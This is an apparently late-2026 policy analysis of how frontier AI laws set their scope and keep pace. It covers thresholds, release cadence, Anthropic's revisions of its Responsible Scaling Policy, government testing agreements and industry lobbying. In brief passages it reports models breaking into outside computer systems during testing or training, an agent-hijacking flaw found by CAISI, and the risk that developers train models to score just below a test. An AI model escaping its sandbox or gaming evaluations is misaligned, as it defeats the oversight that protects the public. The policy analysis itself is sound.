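Revenue is easier to check than compute, and the $500 million revenue test in California and Illinois already exempts small companies from the heaviest duties as more models cross the compute threshold. But the test applies only to developers that have trained a frontier model, so it can't extend the rules to a model below the compute threshold. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, since a well-funded laboratory may build a powerful model before it sells anything.

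Lawmakers could instead define covered models by the models' capabilities, which would match the law's purpose much better but require good tests. Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that a capability condition will be either so vague that companies can't tell whether it applies or so specific that they can train a model to score just below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a company would have less reason to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought the company under the law. The National Security Agency will try this approach for cyber operations with classified tests, but participation is voluntary, so companies have little reason to cheat.

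Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than models, for example with a law covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare this with banking, where a firm's overall conduct affects how risky its products are, and contrast it with drugs, which stay much the same after they leave the factory.

A law that covers companies rather than individual models avoids several problems with compute thresholds. It would cover OpenAI whether its next model was large or small, and nobody would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. It could also address dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a company failing to protect a secret training method from theft, or running hundreds of small models that are more capable as a group than one large model.

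Some parts of American law are moving this way. The FRONTIER Act would reserve its strictest duties for developers above a certain size. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a compromise in which the law would cover a whole company once it trains a single model with more than 10^26 operations. The compute threshold would still identify the right companies fairly well, because most developers of strong small models have also trained very large ones.

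DeepSeek is an awkward exception because its R1 model roughly matched o1 in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it trained with about a third of the compute set by the EU's threshold. A law that applied only to companies that had crossed 10^26 operations might have missed DeepSeek, and so might a spending test. A company could also split itself up to stay under a spending threshold, but courts and bank regulators have long experience of treating related firms as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried that dangerous abilities will spread to many smaller developers, and they admit they have no very good answer to that.

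They expect a spending threshold to need less frequent revision than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. But a dollar threshold also becomes outdated as spending grows. Epoch estimates that investment in the largest training runs has roughly tripled each year. A company whose AI spending grew that fast would go from $100 million to $1 billion in just over two years.

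## Do frequent model releases make rules outdated or easier to correct?

Developers can replace the leading AI model several times in the time a legislature takes to pass one law. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes a count by Epoch AI, which combines many *benchmarks* (standard tests of ability) into one index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until February 2024. By June 2026 the leader had changed another 17 times, and the median leader had held first place for about seven weeks.

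| Rule | Proposed | Main duties apply | Months | Seven-week leads in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | 2 or 3 |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 7 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 14 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 52 | 32 |

The choice of starting date makes some of these laws look better and others look worse. SB 53's author added its main disclosure duties only in July 2025, six months before they applied. Legislators also added the EU's duties late, and those applied 20 months after the political deal of December 2023.

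A new leader may also be only slightly better than the old one, so 14 changes of leader don't make a law 14 times more outdated. New models make a rule outdated when they differ in a way that the rule depends on. A duty to run one named test may not work equally well for every model in Epoch's count, whereas a duty to publish test results works much the same for all of them.

### Two views of rapid change

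Rapid releases could make a rule fit badly before it takes effect. Leicht argues that this happened repeatedly with the EU AI Act. Lawmakers had fitted general-purpose models into a law aimed at finished products. Soon afterward, developers began to rely more on computation while a model is in use and to release models in small steps, which made rules about training and release confusing.

Leicht argues more broadly that any ambitious AI law depends on judging where the technology is going, which nobody can do reliably. Watching where companies put their computing power doesn't help much, because the same chips can train many kinds of system. Waiting for effects on jobs or economic growth could take too long if a new method suddenly makes models much more capable. Lawmakers could write a law that applies only once models reach some measurable level, but voters give them little credit for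 a law that does nothing yet. He makes an exception for transparency rules, which he thinks are useful whichever direction the technology takes.

The opposite view is that every release tests the rule again. After the American nuclear regulator created its combined licence, 34 years passed before a plant licensed that way began operating. If five AI developers each released three frontier models a year, California would have 15 published assessments to learn from in the first year. Officials would soon find out if companies interpret a definition differently or if the summaries contain nothing useful.

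Developers also have to comply again with each model, and they can run a new test on the next one without the expense a utility would face in rebuilding a reactor to meet a new standard. Because developers usually retire old models within a few years, lawmakers have less need for the decades-long exemptions for existing products that caused much of the trouble with aircraft and medical devices.

Each view is right about a different kind of error. Frequent releases quickly expose a rule that is unclear or too burdensome, because companies run into the problem every time. But a test that misses a danger keeps giving reassuring results until somebody is harmed or an outsider finds the flaw. The equivalence rule for medical devices had this weakness despite thousands of applications a year.

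Developers can correct a model quickly when the error is visible. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI's tests and a trial with some users had looked good, although a few expert testers felt that something was off. Users complained almost immediately, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within four days. Flattery is easy to recognise, but few users could tell that a model had become better at helping someone grow a pathogen, and those who could might not report it.

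### How often to revise

A simple model shows how the speed of a technology affects how often a rule should be revised. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured its inputs for an AI law. Suppose each revision makes the rule fit perfectly, and misfit then grows at a steady rate g, so after t years it is gt. Yearly harm is k times the square of the misfit, because a large misfit does disproportionately more harm than a small one. Each revision costs C, and lawmakers revise the rule every T years.

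The harm over one interval is the integral of kg²t² from 0 to T, which is kg²T³/3. Adding the cost of one revision and dividing by T gives the average cost per year:

C/T + kg²T²/3

A longer interval spreads the cost of revising over more years but lets more harm build up. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero:

−C/T² + 2kg²T/3 = 0, so T³ = 3C/(2kg²)

The best interval is therefore the cube root of 3C/(2kg²). If the technology moves eight times as fast, g² is 64 times as large. The cube root of 64 is 4, so the best interval is a quarter as long, and lawmakers should revise only four times as often.

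Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Let k be $3 million.

| Case | g | Cost of each revision | Time between revisions | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow technology, best interval | 1 | $16 million | 2 years | $12 million |
| Fast technology, best interval | 8 | $16 million | 6 months | $48 million |
| Fast technology, old interval | 8 | $16 million | 2 years | $264 million |
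| Fast technology, cheap revisions | 8 | $2 million | 3 months | $12 million |

Even if lawmakers time their revisions as well as possible, the faster technology quadruples the total cost. To offset this fully, they would have to cut the cost of each revision to one-eighth.

If a revision takes a year to come into force, it is a year out of date when it does. For the fast technology, that delay keeps misfit at 8 or more and harm at $192 million a year or more, however often lawmakers revise. Shortening the delay would help more than scheduling extra revisions.

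The model leaves out the problems that frequent revision causes. A company may not invest in a good laboratory for a test that could disappear in six months, and officials can't compare this year's results with last year's if the test has changed. Each revision also gives lobbyists another chance to weaken the rule, so some revisions will increase the misfit. Misfit also probably grows in jumps. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, changed more than many ordinary releases did, and this is a reason to revise rules after important events as well as on fixed dates.

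Different parts of a rule also become outdated at different rates. A duty to report serious incidents may need little change for many years, while a list of required tests may need changing every few months. Reopening the whole law each time a test becomes outdated would be wasteful.

### What "before release" leaves out

A duty to test before release suits a product that is finished before it is sold, but AI developers keep changing their models after release, and people keep finding new ways to use them. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) give an early example in *Frontier AI Regulation*. GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, had been widely available to researchers for nine months before anyone discovered how much better it reasoned when told to "think step by step". Anderljung and Korinek therefore wanted companies to repeat their risk assessments after release if significant new information appeared,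 and regulators to revise safety standards rapidly.

#### Small updates

Repeating a full assessment for every update would be impractical, so a rule needs a way to determine which updates require one. California requires developers to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but each developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides what counts as substantial. A developer could release ten updates in a year, judge each one too small to report, and end up with a very different model.

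Developers used this kind of discretion before any of the state laws applied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without its usual safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March with an "experimental" label and published its first safety document for the model weeks later.

The EU's definition of a substantial modification applies to AI systems, such as hiring software, rather than to the underlying models. It covers a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For models, Commission guidance from July 2025 treats later versions from the same developer as part of one model's life, so the developer's duties continue from one version to the next. Developers that sign the Code of Practice must update their reports on their most capable models at least every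 six months, with some exceptions.

Under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Another company could therefore greatly improve the model with a short stage of reinforcement learning and stay well below the threshold.

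From October 2024, Anthropic instead required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts for better training methods, or after six months' worth of improvements from later training. The second condition meant that small updates would eventually trigger a new assessment. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic analyses a newly released model separately if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. It also publishes a general risk report every three to six months, which should catch gradual changes missed when models are judged one at a time.

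#### Use inside the company

A company may use a model for months before releasing it, including to write code and run experiments for the next model. A test at release can't prevent harm the model does before then. In 2026, models at more than one company got into outside computer systems during testing or training, before a duty tied to release would have applied.

Anthropic's policy covers some of this internal use. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research than the models it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but it can start using the model before publishing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a separate review before internal use.

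According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants a law to go further and require risk assessments when a company starts training a new frontier model and when it starts using one internally, as well as at release. This would suit the way companies work, but there is no finished model to test at the start of training. The assessment would have to rely on forecasts and on the company's security, much as the early approval of a reactor relied on a preliminary design.

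#### Tests that wear out

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to *saturate* within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score too high for the test to separate them. The duties in New York's law will apply 22 months after legislators proposed it, so a benchmark that seemed difficult at the time of the proposal could be useless by then.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has run into a similar limit. It estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If a law required developers to report this figure, regulators might not be able to tell a model that can do two days' work from one that can do two weeks' work.

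A perfect score on a test of dangerous knowledge at least shows that the model has the knowledge. But a saturated test can't show which of two models is more dangerous, or how much more dangerous the next one will be. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance. It now has to argue more generally from whatever evidence it has, which keeps the policy up to date but makes it harder for outsiders to say that the company has failed.

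### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices and cars have also had to decide which software updates need a new approval. The FDA lets makers of AI-enabled devices submit a *predetermined change control plan* with their original application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one, what result the software must achieve, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

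Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software for new brands of scanner and release the new version if it still finds at least 95 per cent of strokes in a fresh set of scans. If the company wants the software to detect tumours too, it has to apply again, because that is a new use.

The FDA proposed approving planned changes to AI devices in advance in 2019, and in February 2020 it accepted a plan for software that guides medical staff through a heart ultrasound. Congress gave the agency explicit authority in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI two years later. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,000 around the end of 2024, but only a small minority had such a plan. Advance approval has proved workable, but there is little public evidence on how well devices perform after such changes,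 so its safety is not yet established.

European car regulators mostly approve a manufacturer's process for making software updates. Under a United Nations regulation adopted in 2020, an authority audits how a manufacturer manages its software and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The EU applied the regulation to new types of vehicle from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from July 2024. Before each update, the manufacturer must work out whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval, such as the brakes or steering. If it does, the manufacturer may need to get the approval extended. Other updates, such as a change to the music player, usually don't need the authority's permission.

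The United States does not approve cars before they are sold, so its regulator deals with faulty software mainly through recalls. In December 2023 Tesla agreed to recall more than two million cars and add warnings to their driver-assistance software, mostly through an inexpensive update sent over the internet. In April 2024, after further crashes involving updated cars, the regulator began investigating whether the fix was good enough. It knew that this fast correction might be inadequate only because it had kept collecting data on crashes.

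The FDA's method would work for modest changes to an AI model, such as making it faster or better at refusing dangerous requests. The developer could describe the change beforehand and set a result the new version must achieve. The method would work badly for a new generation of models, because the developer can't describe abilities it doesn't yet know the model will have.

The European method for cars is more promising for frontier models, since a regulator could check how a developer sorts its updates and then examine only the important ones. But updates to language models are harder to sort. Engineers can usually tell whether an update affects a car's brakes, because the brakes are a separate part, while a single round of training can change a language model's behaviour in many areas at once. Developers would therefore need to run at least a short set of safety tests on every update to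 decide which ones need a full assessment.

### Rules that companies revise themselves

Companies revise their own safety frameworks much faster than legislatures revise laws. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, about one every four months. The first revision came almost 13 months after the original, but the four versions after 3.0 all came within five months of its release.

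These revisions are cheap. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to ask the public beforehand. In terms of the revision model, C is very low, so the policy should fit the technology better than a statute could. The changes so far point in several directions:

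| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Allowed six months' worth of later-training improvements between full assessments, up from three | Frequent testing left too little time for better testing | Looser schedule |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state programmes develop weapons | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards | Wider coverage |
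| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from a security standard | Theft by the few capable employees would add little to the relevant risks | Looser security |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause; added risk reports and public safety goals | One company can't control the risk if its rivals don't act | Weaker limits, more disclosure |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Trust request an outside review | Not given | Stronger oversight |
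| 3.4, July 2026 | Clarified when AI has dramatically sped up AI research | The threshold should capture acceleration, not a steady trend | Narrower threshold |

The February 2026 change was the most controversial. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic replaced that commitment with a short list of things it will do regardless of competitors and a longer list of recommendations for the whole industry. For example, it moved protection against theft by the most capable states to the recommendations. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model in some cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

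Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace of development and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its policy as the product of more than two years of learning about the policy's strengths and shortcomings.

The old commitment was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the original policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could therefore have kept the promise in its policy and used the exception when the promise became inconvenient.

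Other companies have made similar exceptions. In February 2025 Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. Five months later Google added harmful manipulation to its own list. The two companies had access to much of the same research, so evidence alone probably doesn't explain which risks a framework covers.

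### Learning or weakening?

Some of Anthropic's revisions seem to reflect lessons from experience. The company found that testing every three months led to many rushed tests, so it tested less often and tried to test better. It also dropped a rule that developers should use 1 per cent of a model's compute to draw out its abilities, after finding that specific methods like this became outdated. Frequent releases should reveal errors of this kind, and a statute with the same details might still contain them.

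The May 2025 revision narrowed Anthropic's security standard eight days before the company first applied it to a released model, Claude Opus 4. The reasons may have been sound, since the main danger Anthropic had in mind was that many users might get around a model's safeguards, which has little to do with theft by an employee. But Anthropic can't expect much trust when it decides a requirement is unnecessary just before having to meet it.

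Version 3.0 weakened promises that could have been very burdensome for Anthropic, such as halting development or building defences against foreign governments. Most of its additions were reports and goals, which are far less burdensome. New York's legislators similarly removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases but kept disclosure requirements.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place promises it won't keep, and they value the new reports on internal models. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra disclosure. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for instance, reports that the company met a goal on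 finding ways around its safeguards almost three months early, based on its own comparison with outside testers' work.

One argument for the change is that a severe penalty gives a company a reason not to admit that it has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's revisions to its threshold for automated AI research give this argument some support. The company would consider the threshold met if, among other conditions, AI probably caused capabilities to improve at twice their normal pace. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026, and the July revision clarified that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have slowed without AI.

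On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Until then, a sceptic could have seen the July change as a way to avoid ever crossing it. The company based the announcement on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen from current ones. METR had calculated from the unredacted August report that progress was already 1.97 times the normal pace, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic doubted that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July.

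Anthropic may have found this easier to admit because the policy no longer implied that it would pause. That change helps candour more than restraint. Outsiders also can't fully check the decision because Anthropic redacted some of the forecasts behind it.

Anthropic then slowed down, although its policy did not clearly require it to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei attributed the postponement to a higher standard of safety, not to an incident. Companies may therefore do more or less than their frameworks require.

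In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recommends that a law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted, and describes the company's voluntary measures as first steps towards such a law. A company that adopts a strict rule alone is held back while its rivals carry on, so if it can easily revise the rule, competition will tend to push it towards whatever its rivals accept. A law that applied the same wait to every leading developer would remove much of that pressure, though it would be harder to change if 60 days turned out to be the wrong number.

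## Does having few developers make rules easier or harder to change?

The strictest duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws probably apply to fewer than a dozen companies. Officials can deal with each firm individually and hear quickly what is wrong with a rule. But such a small group of rich firms can also easily organise to stop a change they dislike.

### How many companies the rules reach

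The strictest duties apply only to companies that exceed both the 10^26 compute threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the California and New York laws have the same scope, except that New York's adds a few qualifiers, such as an exemption for university research.

Nobody publishes a list of qualifying companies. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, the public knew in 2025 of only two developers, OpenAI and xAI, that had trained a model above the threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) names twelve companies with published safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. Some have probably never trained a model that large, so a reasonable guess is that five to ten companies qualify in late 2026.

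According to Mondaq, the regulated population will grow rapidly, but the number of models can grow much faster than the number of companies because each developer releases several models.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, complicate the count of developers. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best of them trailed the overall leaders by about three months on average. The gap varies by ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed an open-weight model called Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at cyber operations.

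Because later developers can match older models with less compute, the number of companies that can build a model with a given dangerous ability may rise while the number covered by the law stays the same. Once a developer has released a model's weights, thousands of people can alter it, and officials cannot negotiate with all of them. Dealing with only a few firms therefore helps officials mainly with the newest abilities, in the months before others catch up.

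### What officials gain from small numbers

The voluntary testing agreements are the best example of officials working with each developer separately. Developers give government testers access to a model, often before release, and the testers tell the developers what they find.

Some of this testing has led to quick fixes. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its user. In certain conditions, an attacker could use them to take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. CAISI's trial attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse of OpenAI's models, working with versions that would not refuse harmful requests. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve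 model security*, AISI credits its access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards for these findings.

These were corrections to products, but the terms of the agreements have also changed quickly:

| Date | Parties | Main terms on testing |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | US institute with OpenAI and Anthropic | Access to major new models before and after release; joint research |
| July 2025 | UK government with OpenAI | A possible new programme for sharing technical information |
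| December 2025 | UK government with Google DeepMind | Priority technical access for AISI, for 36 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Testing before and after release, including in classified settings |

NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, published the original American terms in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. By May 2026, when NIST published *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI said that developers frequently supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that it had drafted the agreements to allow a rapid response to new advances. Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*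 that it joined because rigorous testing builds trust in AI systems.

The British terms are fairly loose. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from Britain's technology department, says only that cooperation "may include" the new programme. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is firmer about access, and on the same day AISI and the company agreed on joint research, including on ways to monitor a model's written reasoning. Neither memorandum is legally binding. Both also cover the use of the companies' products in public services, and OpenAI's covers data centres. The British government is therefore courting the companies whose models it tests, which could make it reluctant to press them.

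Officials who can improve an agreement without a vote can weaken it just as easily. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. They had earlier made it take down its announcement of the May agreements. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the administration also asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, then reversed that request in October.

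By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent leader. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

A government can also settle matters in private more easily when it deals with only a few firms. In August, Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy. Outsiders have little chance of discovering that a private arrangement was a mistake.

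### How a few firms can block or shape a change

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with large stakes often defeat large groups with small ones. Suppose that blocking a stricter testing rule would save an industry $60 million, and that a lobbying campaign costs $5 million. If six firms share the saving equally, each gains $10 million, so any one of them would be willing to pay for the whole campaign. If 600 firms share it, each gains only $100,000 and would rather let another firm pay. The weaker rule might cost the public $170 million, but that is about 50 cents per American, so few people would write to a senator about it.

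George Stigler, another economist, argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. One of his cases was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be lower where railways carried freight over short distances, and so competed most directly with trucks, and higher where many farmers owned trucks. Road quality mattered too, but the limits partly reflected which groups had influence.

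A company may even defend a rule that costs it money if the rule takes a larger share of its rivals' revenue. Suppose compliance costs every developer $15 million a year. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion, and 2.5 per cent for one that takes in $600 million. The larger company might therefore oppose a cheaper rule that works just as well. But the state laws' revenue test exempts small companies from the heaviest duties, so supporting those laws would do little to keep out start-ups. The laws could still hurt a rival whose revenue has just passed the threshold.

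### Callander's race

In *Regulating AI*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Callander (2025) describes a race between policymakers, who are learning what to regulate, and an industry that is becoming powerful enough to stop them. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, except that lobbying rather than physical infrastructure makes later control difficult.

Callander assumes that people learn about a technology's harms mostly by using it, so policymakers learn faster as the industry grows. But growth also gives the industry political power. The amount of power depends on the industry's money, public sympathy, where its supporters live, and the votes it can deliver through its workers and suppliers. Frontier developers have plenty of money but few employees compared with companies such as carmakers, so their power may not match their market value.

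Policymakers can pass a good rule only if they learn enough to write it before the industry grows large enough to block it. If knowledge and power both depend only on the industry's size, slowing its growth delays both and doesn't change which comes first. Policymakers would do better to learn enough while the industry is smaller, perhaps by testing models before release, or to raise the size at which it can block a rule by keeping market power from turning into political power.

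The chapter also argues that the companies that arrive first gain political influence before their rivals, and can lobby for standards that suit their own technology. Those standards may disadvantage a later entrant with a different approach, which gives it a reason to imitate the leaders. For example, if the first developers persuaded a regulator to adopt a test designed for chatbots, a company building something quite different would have to either comply with a test poorly suited to its product or build a chatbot. Callander calls this kind of lock-in a pure inefficiency.

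Callander suggests giving the work to an independent agency, preferably a new one, although he admits that the industry might capture it. He also suggests keeping the parts of the industry with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and public appeal. If developers compete in politics as well as in the market, their lobbying may also reveal what they know about each other's claims. But he cites his own work with H. Li, which found that stronger market competition makes it harder to get firms to disclose what they know about harms, so having few firms is an advantage in that respect.

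The chapter proposes a theory but does not test it on AI data. Callander's main real-world example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

### What the leading developers have done

Large AI developers have not acted as a single bloc:

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | EU Code of Practice (2025) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
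| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then cautiously favourable | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported it | Signed only the safety chapter | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused | Signed |

Meta said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI objected to its copyright provisions. All five companies and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). It was the only one of the three that all five supported, and it is the only one without government enforcement. Olson's theory explains how a few firms can cooperate once they want the same thing, but Meta and Anthropic have often wanted different things.

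Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. Anthropic said that it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would keep advancing in the meantime, and that it preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. When it explained how it would comply, Anthropic also praised the law for leaving developers flexibility and sparing smaller companies.

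OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 and called it one of the country's strongest frontier safety laws. Mondaq reports that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, written to match the three state laws, on the day the Illinois House passed the bill. A few days later, OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which a federal law would adopt what the states had already done (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

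This is roughly what we would expect from increasing returns. OpenAI can use one framework in three states, and a fourth state with different requirements would create more work, so the company now has a reason to defend the common text even if someone finds a better one. But a company that thought the laws were good would do the same.

The laws seem to have changed behaviour a little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also finds that the frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

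Political spending fits Callander's theory better than the endorsements do. The political group Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes what it sees as a patchwork of state rules, and its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own groups for state elections. But some of the industry's money supports AI safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour them.

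### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would require large developers to test their models, publish the findings and hire outside evaluators. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the draft would cover a developer only if it builds very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

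The bill's enforcement provisions were controversial. Only the Commerce Department could act to stop a dangerous model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge that the danger was imminent. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Critics thought the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it set no standards for evaluators and made it much harder to block a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

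*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post by the blogger thezvi, concluded that Anthropic was protecting its business and feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. The post also quotes Bullock, who was more generous. He called the bill "pretty reasonable", said it gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act, and suggested that a cautious person might not trust the executive branch with the power to shut down models. Anthropic had a particular reason for such caution, since the government had forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

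Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft translated ideas the company had published months earlier and left out some things the company wanted. He said any override of state law should be narrow and come with a generally stronger national policy. He also promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reprints his statement.

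The episode supports Callander's claim that an early company can steer policy, since a developer was supplying legislators with text for a law that would govern it. It fits Stigler's theory less well, because the draft would spare most new entrants. The critics were also few and highly motivated, so they too had the advantage Olson describes, and within four days they got a promise of revision. But they could object only because somebody leaked the draft.

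### When does influence become capture?

None of these endorsements proves *regulatory capture*, in which an industry's influence makes a rule serve the industry instead of the public. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a demanding test in 2014, under which someone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, then show that the policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused the move.

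California's law meets part of this test. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, describes it as weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. The final version was closer than SB 1047 to what several developers had asked for. But the governor's expert group also recommended transparency, and nobody has shown that SB 1047 would have served the public better. There is good evidence that the industry influenced the law, but whether that amounts to capture depends on an unsettled argument about policy.

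### Boeing and its regulator

Aviation shows how a regulator can come to rely on a few companies after working with them for decades. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large airliners. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, because they know the aircraft best and the agency could not hire enough engineers to replace them. By the time of the 737 MAX, roughly 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

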